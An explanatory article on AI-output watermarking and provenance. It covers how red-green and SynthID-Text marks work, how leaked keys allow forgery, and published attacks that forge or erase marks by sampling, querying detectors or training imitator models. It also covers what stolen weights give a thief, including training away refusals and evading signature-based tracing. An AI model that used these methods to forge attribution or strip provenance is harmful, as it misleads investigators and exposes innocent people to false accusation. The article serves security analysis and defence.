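2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, γ (gamma), might be a quarter.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green word, and the model draws its next word as usual.

A bonus of 2, which the researchers used in many of their tests, multiplies a green word's odds against any red word by about 7.4. This has little effect after "Barack", where "Obama" is almost certain whatever its colour, but a large effect where several words would fit equally well. The lists change with the preceding words, so the text as a whole doesn't favour any particular word and readers don't notice the watermark.

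The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the lists again for each word, counts the green words, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of words and g the number of green ones. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words over what chance would give. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a random swing.

A text of 200 words with a green share of 0.25 would contain 50 green words on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so it needs 75 to reach a threshold of z = 4. At that threshold, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector caught 99.4% of about 500 texts of roughly this length marked with a bonus of 2. They put the false-alarm rate at 3 in 100,000, using a bell-curve approximation. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026), which still uses a version of the scheme, computes the exact probability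 instead.

### Forging with the key

Suppose a thief has the key and wants a company's model to appear responsible for a leaflet telling people to stop taking their heart medicine. He writes the leaflet himself, or has another company's model write it, and picks the green word wherever two words would fit. Of the leaflet's 200 words, 120 are green, so the score is (120 − 50) / 6.1, or about 11.4. The chance of an ordinary writer scoring that high by luck is below one in a trillion trillion.

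A count of 120 green words in 200 would not look suspicious either. With a bonus of 2, the real model chooses green 71% of the time where every word is about equally suitable, or 142 words in 200, and less often where the context narrows the choice. A careful thief could aim for whatever score the company's own output usually gets.

The detector correctly tests the hypothesis that the writer had "no knowledge of the red list rule", but a high score refutes only that hypothesis. While only the company has the key, evidence that the writer knew the rule is enough to identify the company's model. After a leak, text written with the stolen key also passes the test, and the detector can't distinguish it from the company's.

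The thief can also add the watermark to somebody else's writing. If he replaces enough words in a student's essay with synonyms from the green list, her school's detector will flag it as machine-written.

A leaked key also makes the watermark easier to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-word text from a strict version of the scheme, in which half the vocabulary is green and the model never uses a red word. Changing a word can turn both it and the next word red, because each word's list depends on the word before it. An attacker who changes 200 words without the key creates about 200 red words, and the score is still about 19. With the key, he can choose replacements that turn both words red each time, which creates 400 red words and lowers the score to 6.3. That is still well above the threshold, and he would have to change about a quarter of the words to erase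 the mark.

The simplest version of the scheme has no key. It hashes the preceding word with a published function, so anyone can run the detector and therefore forge the mark. A secret key prevents this only while it stays secret. Outsiders can also learn part of the rule without stealing the key, by studying enough marked text.

### SynthID-Text

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, uses its key differently but has the same weakness. It picks each word by a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

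In a version with three rounds, the software first hashes the last four tokens together with the key. The hash determines three lists, each giving every word in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1. The model then draws eight candidates from its ordinary probabilities, and a likely word may be drawn several times. The software pairs the candidates, and in each pair the word with the higher score on the first list advances, with ties broken at random. It compares the four remaining candidates in pairs using the second list and the last two using the third, and the model outputs the winner.

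The detector recomputes the lists and averages the scores of all the words. Ordinary writing averages about one half, and marked text somewhat more. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds, which give the detector more evidence per word than fewer rounds would. With two candidates in each match, the watermark doesn't change how often the model chooses each word, averaged over the possible hashes. In a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

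The secret key for a SynthID Text watermark is a short list of random whole numbers. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends using 20 to 30. A thief who copies the list and a few settings can run the published software with them. Google's developer guide, *SynthID*, advises storing this configuration securely and privately, because otherwise the watermark "may be trivially replicable by others".

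The hash works on tokens, so the thief needs a model with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the victim's, or he has to adjust the wording afterwards. The guide notes that honest developers' models can share one configuration and one detector if they use the same tokenizer. Sharing saves work, but a single leak then exposes every model that uses the configuration. Hugging Face advises giving each model its own.

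The guide also lets developers keep the detector private, answer queries over the internet, or release it for anyone to download. The detector needs the keys to compute its scores, so developers who release the whole detector also release the keys, which can be used to forge the watermark. Cryptographers are working on watermarks that anyone could check without being able to make them.

### Why a leaked key is hard to withdraw

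When a certificate authority revokes a certificate, a checking tool can tell which files are affected because each signed file contains a copy of its certificate. Watermarked text contains nothing that identifies its key, so the detector has to test the text against every key it still accepts.

The company can start using a new key within hours, but it can't re-mark what the model has already written, because people have pasted that text into emails, essays and websites the company doesn't control. If the old key stays in the detector, forged text will still be attributed to the model. Removing the key prevents this, but then the detector can't recognize anything the model wrote under it.

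Removing a leaked watermark key from the detector is the closest thing to revoking a certificate. It does less harm in one respect, because it only destroys evidence that a machine was involved, whereas revoking a camera's certificate discredits honest photographs. The people who gain most from the key's removal are those who passed off machine-written text as their own.

A watermark has no timestamp, but an outside record can sometimes show that a passage predates the leak, for instance if a newspaper printed it or an archive saved the page. Most text has no such record, and even when one exists, the company has to know when the leak happened.

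Google's image watermark has a similar problem. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that Google can update the software that reads the mark at any time, but cannot change the marks on images already in circulation. As versions of the mark accumulate, the detector has to look for all of them. This takes more computing power, makes it harder to decide whether an image is marked, and can let weaknesses carry over from one version to the next.

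A company that keeps records of what its model produces can also require marked content to match one of those records before accepting the mark. Gowal and colleagues suggest this as a defense against forged images, though they expect companies would have to delete records after a while because false matches increase as the database grows. Dathathri and colleagues point out that doing this for text would mean storing everyone's conversations with the model.

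### Changing keys before they leak

A company can limit the damage from a leak by changing its watermark key regularly. If the key changes every week, a thief who copies one key can imitate only that week's output. The detector also identifies which key fits a text, which shows roughly when the model wrote it. A passage that fits a key from March but was already online in January must be a forgery.

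After two years, though, the detector has about 100 keys to try, and each gives a human-written text another chance to score highly by luck. At a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 per key, the chance that at least one of 100 keys gives a false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100, or about 0.3%. To get back to the original overall rate, the company must cut each key's false-alarm rate to a hundredth of what it was, which means raising the threshold from 4 to about 5.

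| | One key | 100 keys, same threshold | 100 keys, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for z | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Green words needed in 200 | 75 | 75 | 81 |
| False alarms per million human texts | about 30 | about 3,000 | about 30 |

Requiring six more green words makes little difference to detecting a strong watermark in a long text. In the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lowered the detection rate from 99.4% to 98.8% when the bonus was 2. When the bonus was 1, which distorts the text less, the rate fell from 72.9% to 48.2%. The higher threshold also makes watermarks in short texts harder to detect, because z grows with the square root of the length for a given proportion of green words. A threshold of 5 therefore needs about 56% more text than a threshold of 4.

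Trying several keys on each text produces more false alarms, and how many more depends heavily on how strict the detector is for each key. The experiments on SynthID-Text compared methods at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector that tried 100 keys at 1% each would flag about 63% of all human writing. The 1% rate is a setting for benchmarks, and Google may well use a stricter one in practice.

If a detector starts out strict, adding keys raises its threshold slowly. By the same approximation, even 10,000 keys would raise it only to 86 green words in 200. The practical work of changing keys may be the bigger deterrent. Hugging Face says every SynthID-Text configuration needs a detector trained to recognise it, and recommends training it on at least 10,000 example texts. The red-green detector needs no training, so changing its key takes less work.

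A higher threshold protects innocent writers from being flagged by accident, but it doesn't stop a thief, because the leaflet with 120 green words clears any of these thresholds. Changing keys regularly helps against theft only because the company can drop the stolen key and keep the other 99, and it can do that only if it knows which key the thief took. A thief who broke into the detector probably has all 100.

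### Which companies watermark text?

Google and Anthropic both watermark text from their models. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, according to Dathathri and colleagues. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply apparently from Google staff first denied that Google also marks text that other companies' software requests from Gemini. The reply was corrected in August 2026 to say that it does.

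Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works*, published on 14 August 2026, announced that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August, the Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic has since extended the watermark to many older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Six of those models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

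Anthropic writes that other major developers have signed the same European code of practice and will add their own watermarks, but it doesn't name them. OpenAI uses SynthID for media, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT's text is watermarked.

The Claude watermark also covers text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The watermark is added as the model generates each word, so the servers in those data centres must also have access to a key. Anthropic does not disclose whether each cloud service has a separate key. If they share one, a thief could steal it from any of them and compromise the watermark everywhere.

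Few people can check Anthropic's or Google's text watermarks. Anthropic offers detection in a private preview to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses. Google had no public tool for checking Gemini's text, according to the forum thread, and the detector it released to developers works only with their own keys. Restricting detection makes it harder for outsiders to probe the watermark. But someone falsely accused because of a forged mark may be unable to run the test themselves, and fewer people can notice a run of suspicious results.

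Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" because, for example, Claude may only have translated or proofread the text, or someone may have altered it afterwards. It doesn't mention that someone other than Anthropic might have applied the mark.

### One system, several companies

SynthID is far more widespread in images, video and audio. In October 2025 Gowal and colleagues counted more than ten billion images and video frames. PPC Land reports that by 19 May 2026 Google had counted over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. By October the figure was more than 180 billion items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). If the last two counts cover the same things, the total was growing by more than half a billion a day. If a company took a month to discover a theft, a huge amount of its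 genuine material would by then carry the compromised mark.

The public detector that Google opened in October accepts images, video and audio but not text. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the detector limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks, which slows its use as an oracle. It returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", and Google admits that in very rare cases it detects a watermark in content that never had one. People make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products.

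In May, Google named ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as one of the adopters, but the detector launched with only Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao.

Companies can use the same text watermarking method with different keys. Anthropic uses Google's published method, but writes that its key cannot detect another company's text because that company would have a different key. A leak of Google's key would therefore not let anyone forge Claude's watermark.

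The position for images is less clear. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Gemini recognises only Google's marks and OpenAI's website only OpenAI's, so the companies' marks must differ in some way. The difference is probably in the payload, a short hidden message in the watermark. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners can carry a 136-bit payload, and Gowal and colleagues write that payloads have to distinguish customers who use the same watermarking system.

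Companies with different payloads may still share the same secret. In an image watermark, the main secret is a pair of trained neural networks, one that embeds the mark and one that reads it. If every partner has the same embedding network, a thief who copied it from one company might be able to insert another company's payload, unless each payload depended on a key that only its owner held. Gowal and colleagues discuss payloads derived from private keys, but neither they nor the companies have published how the partners' payloads work.

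Google is also a common point of failure, much as RSA was for its customers' tokens. Its public detector reads all four companies' marks, so Google holds in one place what is needed to detect them all, unless the detector passes files to the partners' own systems.

Giving each company its own secret would protect the companies more than it would protect the public detector's result. According to the detector's explanation, as Rijo reports it, a positive result means that an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, likewise describes the detector as a way to find out whether content came from Google "or tools from our industry partners". A forger who only wants a real photograph dismissed as AI-made can therefore use any partner's stolen secret, and will look for the partner with the weakest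 security. To falsely attribute the image to OpenAI specifically, the forger would need a mark that OpenAI's own checker accepts.

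## Can watermarks be forged without stealing the key?

Outsiders can forge several published watermarks without the key, though the cost and success rate vary widely. A stolen key is worth little for a watermark that can be forged this way.

In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich published a way to forge a text watermark by learning some of the word preferences that the key produces, without learning the key itself. The attacker collects many answers from the marked model, counts which words follow each word or short phrase, and compares the counts with ordinary writing. Words that turn up unusually often after a given phrase are probably on the green list for that phrase. The attacker then has a different model write whatever he wants and nudges it towards those words, so that the detector attributes the text to the company.

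*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) reports that this method forged leading red-green watermarks more than 80% of the time. A forgery counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the writing as good and the detector accepted it at a setting that flags one in a thousand unmarked texts.

### Why SynthID-Text is harder to learn

The same researchers then tried the attack on SynthID-Text, using 30,000 watermarked answers of 800 tokens each, or about 24 million tokens. They started from an older red-green scheme and changed it into SynthID-Text one step at a time to see which parts of Google's design mattered.

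The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the older scheme, which hashed the last three tokens. Hashing four tokens cut the success rate to 15%. The attacker learns by seeing the same context repeatedly, and most four-token sequences are too rare for that, even in 24 million tokens. Adding Google's knockout tournament lowered the rate to 9%. SynthID-Text also leaves a word unmarked if the same context has already appeared in the answer, so the attacker learns less from repeated phrases. Adding that feature lowered the rate to 4%.

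The success rate rose to 15% when the attack used 90,000 answers instead of 30,000. At that rate, a forger would need about seven attempts for each text that passed, but he could identify that text only if he could run the detector himself.

### Training another model on marked text

A language model trained on another model's watermarked output picks up some of the watermark. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) used this effect to forge watermarks. They trained a small model on about 10,000 watermarked texts and compared its word preferences before and after training. When the change in preferences is averaged over many contexts, most of it should come from the watermark. They then amplified this average change and added it to the scores an unwatermarked model used to choose each word.

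Between 51% and 97% of the forgeries of a red-green watermark passed a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand. For SynthID-Text, 80% or more of the forgeries passed on a collection of general prompts, but on book reports 8% passed for one pair of models and 1% for another.

Even the high figure may be partly due to a badly set detector. Unmarked text from the small models should almost never have passed, but 2% to 10% of it did. On the book reports, 2% to 3% of unmarked text passed, so the attack achieved almost nothing there. An and colleagues do not explain why SynthID-Text was so much easier to forge on one set of prompts than on the other, and they tested only 100 texts at a time.

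*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) needed far less material. It trained a small model on 100 pairs of texts, each an ordinary passage and a watermarked model's rewrite of it. The small model rewrote the ordinary passages and was rewarded for keeping the meaning and for choosing words that the watermarked rewrite made more likely. Training took about an hour and a half on four graphics cards.

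Afterwards, 58% of its rewrites passed the detector of a red-green watermark with a one-word context and kept their meaning. The rate was 55% for Unigram, a watermark that uses one green list throughout. The most surprising result was 62% for PF, a watermark that hashes the last eight tokens. The rate was about 6% for models trained only on 10,000 marked texts.

The model probably had not learned PF's key. The 100 training texts contain about 50,000 tokens, and hardly any eight-token sequence would occur twice in them. A model trained on a different watermark, with a different key, also passed PF's detector 47% of the time. When the researchers doubled the number of training pairs, the success rate against PF fell to 25%. Perhaps the detector gives high scores to a certain kind of writing whether or not it is watermarked. If so, a falsely accused person would be no better off, but the company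 would have to repair its detector, because guarding or replacing the key would not help.

Copying a model does not always copy its watermark. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, trained models to imitate the way GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others grade answers. They report that their attack holds up against ownership tracing, in which a company looks for its watermark in a suspected copy. But they trained their copies on scores and rankings, and a score offers few word choices in which to embed a watermark. The result is therefore weak evidence about models trained on essays or news stories.

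### Questioning the model or the detector

An attacker who can query the model directly can prompt it with the context he needs, instead of waiting for that context to recur in collected text. An attack called DE-MARK does this with carefully chosen prompts and infers from the responses which words the watermark favours.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, ran DE-MARK against four versions of the red-green watermark and produced 100 forgeries for each. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries but only 56% to 80% of the genuine marked texts. Forging lowered the quality of the writing, however, and only 47% to 64% of the forgeries both passed the detector and got an adequate score from an automatic judge of quality. Not counting preparation, each batch of 100 took about 20,000 queries and 11 to 12 hours, or roughly 200 queries and seven minutes per text.

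The attack worked just as well when the watermark hashed three words as when it hashed one. A longer context therefore gives less protection against an attacker who can ask questions than against one who can only collect samples. Li and colleagues did not try this kind of forgery on SynthID-Text, but it may be possible in principle, because Jovanović and colleagues found that SynthID-Text promotes the same words each time a given context appears.

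DE-MARK used the model's probabilities for each candidate word. A company can refuse to reveal these, but that would help only somewhat. An and colleagues also tested a version that needs only finished answers, and 70% to 90% of its forgeries passed a red-green watermark detector.

Li and colleagues also repeated the 2024 counting attack, but the detector accepted only 0% to 1% of their forgeries. An and colleagues got 4% to 28% with the same attack, while its inventors reported more than 80%. These figures could all be correct, because the models, settings and definitions of success differed. But a watermark that survives one team's attempt may still fail when another team tunes the attack better.

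A forger can also query the detector, as the HiddenLayer researchers did with Amazon's checker when they forged the Titan watermark. How quickly this works depends on what the detector returns. Suppose the watermark uses a single green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and the detector returns an exact score. A text of 200 words has 50 green ones, the number expected by chance, and needs 75 to pass. Each synonym the forger tries in place of a red word has about a one-in-four chance of being green, so he needs around 100 queries to gain the missing 25 words. If the detector answers only yes or no, he learns much less from each query. Huang and colleagues describe attacks of this type as query-intensive and often impractical, because they need access to the detector.

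### Editing text that already carries the mark

The easiest forgery is a small edit to a genuine watermarked text. For example, someone asks the company's model for a leaflet about heart medicine and changes "do not stop taking" to "stop taking". The watermark survives because nearly all the words are still the model's.

A forger can also make larger changes and leave the watermark detectable. Suppose 120 of the leaflet's 200 words are green, which gives a score of 11.4, and detection requires a score of 4. The forger replaces 20 scattered words. If each word's list depends only on the word before it, this disturbs up to 40 words, and the score falls to about 9.1. If each list depends on the last four words, it disturbs up to 100, and the score is still about 5.7.

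Companies want their watermarks to survive ordinary editing, but every watermark that does has this weakness. Anthropic writes that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely. Guarding the key doesn't prevent this kind of forgery. However, the forger can't change the original very much, and a company that keeps records of its model's output could show the original.

A forger who wants to choose the whole content can sometimes get the model to write it for him. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. A forger could invent a politician's statement in French, have Claude translate it into English, and get a text with a genuine watermark. This is misuse in place, and the only obstacle is that the model might refuse. The detector would correctly identify the words as Claude's, but a reader might wrongly conclude that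 Claude had also made up the story.

### Resisting forgery or surviving a rewrite

A text watermark that is hard to learn tends to be easy to erase, because its detector needs more of the surrounding text to be unchanged.

Suppose someone rewrites a marked text and each word has a 70% chance of surviving. With one fixed green list, 70% of the evidence remains. If the list depends on the previous word, a word counts only if both it and its neighbour survive, which leaves 0.7², or 49%. If the list depends on the previous four words, all five have to survive, and only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, remains. But depending on more words also makes the watermark harder to forge, because an attacker sees a fixed list in use at every word but may see the list for a particular four-word phrase only once.

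In November 2026, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues measured both forgery and erasure for nine watermarks in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*. They attacked each watermark on two language models, giving the forger between 200 and 12,000 marked texts but no access to the detector. The detector was set to misclassify 5% of unmarked text as marked, so a forgery rate near 5% means the attacker had learned nothing. For erasure, they measured how much of the detector's ability to tell marked from unmarked text was removed by the most damaging edit.

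| Watermark | What the hidden preference depends on | Forgeries accepted | Signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing; it never changes | 100% | 15–18% |
| Red-green, short context | The last word | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| SIR | The meaning of the text so far | 87–94% | 22–25% |
| SemStamp and k-SemStamp | The meaning of a sentence | 96–99% | 100% |
| Red-green, long context | The last few words | 5–7% | 80–93% |
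| DiPmark | The last few words | 8–9% | 91–92% |
| SynthID-Text | The last few words | 6–9% | 66–68% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33–56% | 53–60% |

SemStamp and its variant use so few categories of meaning that an attacker soon learns them, and deleting the text's punctuation is enough to erase the watermark.

Carmona and colleagues' own scheme, KeyedLex, sorts sentences into four groups by their mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes, and gives each group a secret green list. Each sentence's group determines which list is used for the next sentence. Rewriting a sentence usually changes its words more than its grammar, and even a change in grammar does not by itself destroy the evidence, because the detector tries all four lists. KeyedLex is easier to forge than SynthID-Text but somewhat harder to erase.

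The researchers also measured how much stealing KeyedLex's secret lists would help a forger. On one of the two models, forgers without the lists succeeded at most 33% of the time, while a forger given the lists succeeded 56% of the time. A thief who also had the marking software could presumably do better.

Carmona and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that schemes like SynthID-Text "cannot be forged". Their forger had at most 12,000 watermarked texts, while Jovanović and colleagues reached a 15% success rate with 90,000, at a much stricter detector setting. Results for models trained to imitate watermarked text also conflict. In this comparison, a model trained on 10,000 texts marked with SynthID-Text passed 5% to 9% of the time, barely better than chance, while An and colleagues reported 80% or more on one set of prompts. An and colleagues amplify the watermark signal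 after training, which may explain part of the gap, but even without amplification their model passed more than 30% of the time on those prompts. Most of the evidence suggests that SynthID-Text is hard to forge from samples, but An and colleagues' result remains an unexplained exception.

The finding matters because the large companies have chosen this family of watermarks. Carmona and colleagues report that OpenAI now marks its models' text, as Google and Anthropic already did, using a method OpenAI described in October 2026. They tested SynthID-Text as Google released it because the versions Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public.

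The tradeoff is that almost anyone can remove the mark. Jovanović and colleagues found that an ordinary paraphrasing program erased SynthID-Text's watermark in more than 90% of attempts, compared with 2% and 26% for two older schemes. Easy removal is a serious defect if the watermark is meant to catch students who hand in machine-written essays, but it is a lesser problem than easy forgery when the watermark is used to decide who is responsible for a harmful text.

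### Forged marks in images

With some image watermarks, a forger needs only one marked picture. Ruhr University Bochum describes two attacks on semantic watermarks, which an image generator embeds while creating a picture instead of adding them afterward. Researchers had considered these marks especially robust.

Image generators work on a compressed internal description of a picture. In the first attack, the forger slightly adjusts a real photograph until its internal description resembles that of the watermarked picture. The photograph looks almost unchanged, with slightly shifted edges and a little blurring, but the detector finds the watermark. In the second attack, the forger converts the watermarked picture back into its internal description and has a generator produce a new image from it with a different prompt. The new image can show anything the forger prompts for, and it still carries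 the watermark.

Both attacks work across generators of different designs, so the forger does not need a copy of the company's model. When the team presented the work in June 2025, there was no effective defence.

These attacks don't transfer directly to SynthID's image watermark, which a separate neural network is trained to embed. People disagree about whether outsiders can forge that watermark. In April 2026 somebody claimed to have reverse-engineered it, and Google denied the claim.

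### When the key is the real barrier

Stealing the key makes the largest difference for text watermarks in which the marking of each word depends on the few words before it. An outsider has to collect tens of thousands of the model's answers and still fails to forge the watermark most of the time, while a thief with the key can mark a text on any subject at the first attempt.

The thief's forgeries would also be harder to expose. Jovanović and colleagues examined 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text with learned preferences and found statistical traces of forgery in the texts. With enough text from the same forger, a company could distinguish the forgeries from its own model's output. The traces arise because the forger knows the preferences only for contexts he has seen, whereas a thief with the key knows them for every context.

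SynthID-Text has an optional detector that might hold up against both learned forgeries and stolen keys. It is trained on the marked model's own answers, so it responds partly to the watermark and partly to that model's style. It cut the success rate of the strongest learned forgeries from 15% to 5%. It should also hinder someone who has stolen the key but not the model weights, since they have to write with a different model, though Jovanović and colleagues did not test that case.

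The key is a much weaker barrier for a watermark with a fixed list, a one-word context or a preference based on meaning. An outsider can often forge such a mark after collecting a few hundred or a few thousand texts, so a company that uses one would gain more from changing the scheme than from securing the key. For the semantic image watermarks that the Bochum team attacked, the key offers hardly any protection once a single marked picture is public.

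Digital signatures are much harder to forge without the key than any of these watermarks, because collecting even millions of signed photographs doesn't help a forger sign a new one.

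## What does a thief gain from stolen model weights?

A thief who steals model weights can run the company's model on his own machines, where the company can't log his use or enforce its rules, and can try to train away the model's refusals. Whether the output carries the company's watermark depends on which part of the system adds it. A thief who steals a watermark key instead can mark any text, but he has to write the text himself or use another model.

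### Marks that other software adds

Text watermarks like Google's and Anthropic's work through the sampler, the separate program that picks each word from the scores the weights produce, and are not in the weights. A thief who runs the weights with an ordinary sampler gets unmarked text. The text also has no Content Credentials, because the signing key is not in the weights either.

Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Its software adds a watermark to each finished picture, but Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that a user can prevent this by disabling a single line of code.

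The thief has forged nothing in this case, but he has made it harder for the company to deny responsibility. Suppose police find an unmarked guide to defrauding pensioners. The company marks all its chatbot's text, so it says the guide is not its own. Before the theft, the missing mark was evidence that neither the company's service nor its model had written the guide, unless somebody had paraphrased the mark away. After the theft, it is evidence only about the service. If nobody has discovered the theft, the company will go on making the broader denial in good faith. The missing mark won't attract attention either. Even among images, where watermarks are more common, most in circulation have none, according to *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026).

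A thief who has both the weights and the watermark key can also run the company's sampler, producing text that matches the service's in both style and watermark. SynthID-Text's optional detector, which responds partly to the model's style, would probably accept this text.

### Marks trained into the weights

Fernandez and colleagues designed Stable Signature for the case in which a model leaks. Many image generators first build a picture in a compressed form, and a part of the model called the decoder turns it into pixels. The researchers changed only the decoder:

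1. They trained two neural networks together, one to hide a 48-bit message in a picture and one to read it back after cropping or compression. They then threw away the hiding network and kept the reader.
2. They trained the decoder a little further, on fewer than 500 pictures, until the reader found one chosen message in everything the decoder drew. A penalty for visible changes kept the pictures looking the same. This took about a minute on one graphics card.

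A thief who copies this model has no separate marking step to switch off. To check a picture, the company reads 48 bits from it and counts how many match its own signature. An unmarked picture matches about 24 by chance, and requiring at least 41 matches keeps the false alarm rate below one in a million. With the threshold set for one false alarm in a billion, the check still detected the signature in 99% of unaltered pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area.

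Further training can remove the watermark. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) found this hard to do without spoiling the pictures, but he notes that another team did it in 2024 with little loss of quality.

A stolen decoder can also mark pictures the model did not generate. The decoder was trained to add the signature while reconstructing existing photographs, so it should mark a real photograph that is passed through the model. The thief could then present the photograph as the company's AI-generated image.

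For text, *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a watermark placed in a few small parts of the model. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word through only a few of them. In the paper's scheme, Watermarking of Experts (WoE), a secret seed selects three experts and a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The researchers trained those three experts to favour green words and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one of the eight models they tested, the seed chose the three from 1,020 candidates.

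To look for the mark, the company needs only the suspect text, which it runs through its own copy of the model. It finds the places where the router chooses a marked expert, counts how often the next word is green, and compares that count with what the unmarked version of the model would have produced. With texts of 300 tokens, the test detected 92.5% of marked texts on average and wrongly flagged about 1% of unmarked ones. With 100 tokens, it detected only about half of marked texts.

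A thief can weaken the mark without knowing where it is. For two of the models, te Lintelo and colleagues measured how many marked texts the test still caught:

| What the thief does | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the stolen model as it is | 95% | 92% |
| Stores each weight with only 4 bits | 90% | 86% |
| Trains the model further for 1,000 steps | 60% | 66% |
| Trains a different model on its output | 79% | 81% |
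| Has another model paraphrase its text | 35% | 57% |

If the thief trains a different model on the stolen model's output, people may blame the company for text from a model it didn't build.

Another team got much worse results with WoE. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) reported that WoE had an average success rate of 18.5% across five models, and below 5% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The two teams measured success differently, which may explain part of the gap, and each was comparing its own scheme with a rival's. A company would want a third team's results before relying on WoE.

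WoE may also be open to forgery. Its green list stays the same throughout a text, as the Unigram watermark's does. In tests by Carmona and colleagues, outsiders forged Unigram every time. WoE's preference acts on only some of the words, so learning its list should take more text than learning Unigram's. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested attempts to remove the WoE mark but not to forge it.

### Marks that a separate network adds

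In SynthID's image watermark and others like it, the weights of the network that adds the mark serve as the key. A thief who copies them can mark any photograph without the image generator. The generator alone would give him only unmarked pictures, but he may well find both, because every picture has to pass through the marking network before it reaches the user.

The separate network that reads the watermark needs the same protection, even though it is only used for checking. Anyone who has it can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the message the network outputs, then adjust a picture step by step until it outputs the message they want. Fernandez used a leaked reader this way to erase watermarks with less visible damage than other methods. He points out that an attacker with one of another user's generated images could also copy that user's signature onto an ordinary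 picture. A company that gave its reader to fifty newsrooms so they could check pictures themselves would also be giving all fifty the means to forge its watermark.

### Tests for the model itself

Investigators can sometimes identify a model's output even when nobody has marked it. *IncreFA* (2026) describes a method for images that works backwards from a picture to the internal description from which a suspected model would have generated it. If the model can rebuild the picture almost exactly from that description, it probably made the original. The test usually requires the model's weights, so outsiders can rarely run it. A thief who has the weights can run it before publishing a picture to confirm that investigators would trace the picture to the company.

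For text, a checker can run the model again. A sampler makes its random choices with numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. The model should write nearly the same text again if given the same weights, prompt and seed, with occasional differences because computers round numbers slightly differently. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* to check whether a server ran the model it was supposed to run.

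A company can check whether its model produced a text by running the model again with the same prompt and seed. Text from a stolen copy also passes this check if the thief can supply the prompt and seed he used. To tell whether the text came from its own service, the company needs a record of the prompts and seeds that the service used.

Some checks require only that the operator send a summary of the model's internal calculations along with the text. The checker then runs the text through the model to see whether the summary matches. Rinberg and colleagues note that a dishonest operator could write any text, run it through the model and compute a matching summary. A thief with stolen weights could do this for a leaflet he wrote by hand, so a match wouldn't even be evidence that the model wrote it.

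Companies sometimes return the probabilities of the candidate words along with an answer, and these probabilities contain a signature too. Near the end of its calculation, a typical language model scales its internal numbers to a fixed length, so every result lies on a sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere in a way that depends on the weights. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that each model's results therefore lie on its own many-dimensional ellipse. The candidate probabilities for a single word of the answer are enough to identify the model, and the test even distinguished the final version of one model from the version saved just before it.

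To fake such probabilities, an outsider would first have to work out the ellipse from the model's answers. With known methods, doubling the model's width makes that calculation take about 64 times longer, so it is impractical for large models. A thief with the weights already has the ellipse, which Finlayson and colleagues compare to a secret key shared by the people who write messages and the people who check them.

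A later version of the idea needs only the order in which the model ranks the candidate words. A model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that building another model with the same set of orders is computationally intractable in general. If someone publishes a company's supposed weights, anyone who can get a few rankings from the company's service can check whether the weights could have produced those rankings, which could help a victim of theft.

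This signature is fragile. After one step of further training, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the altered model could not have produced any of the full rankings the researchers tested. A thief who wants investigators to trace his output to the company must therefore leave the weights unchanged, but he can avoid being traced this way by training the model briefly. Checking either kind of signature also requires the probabilities or rankings of the words the model didn't choose, which a published text such as a leaflet doesn't contain.

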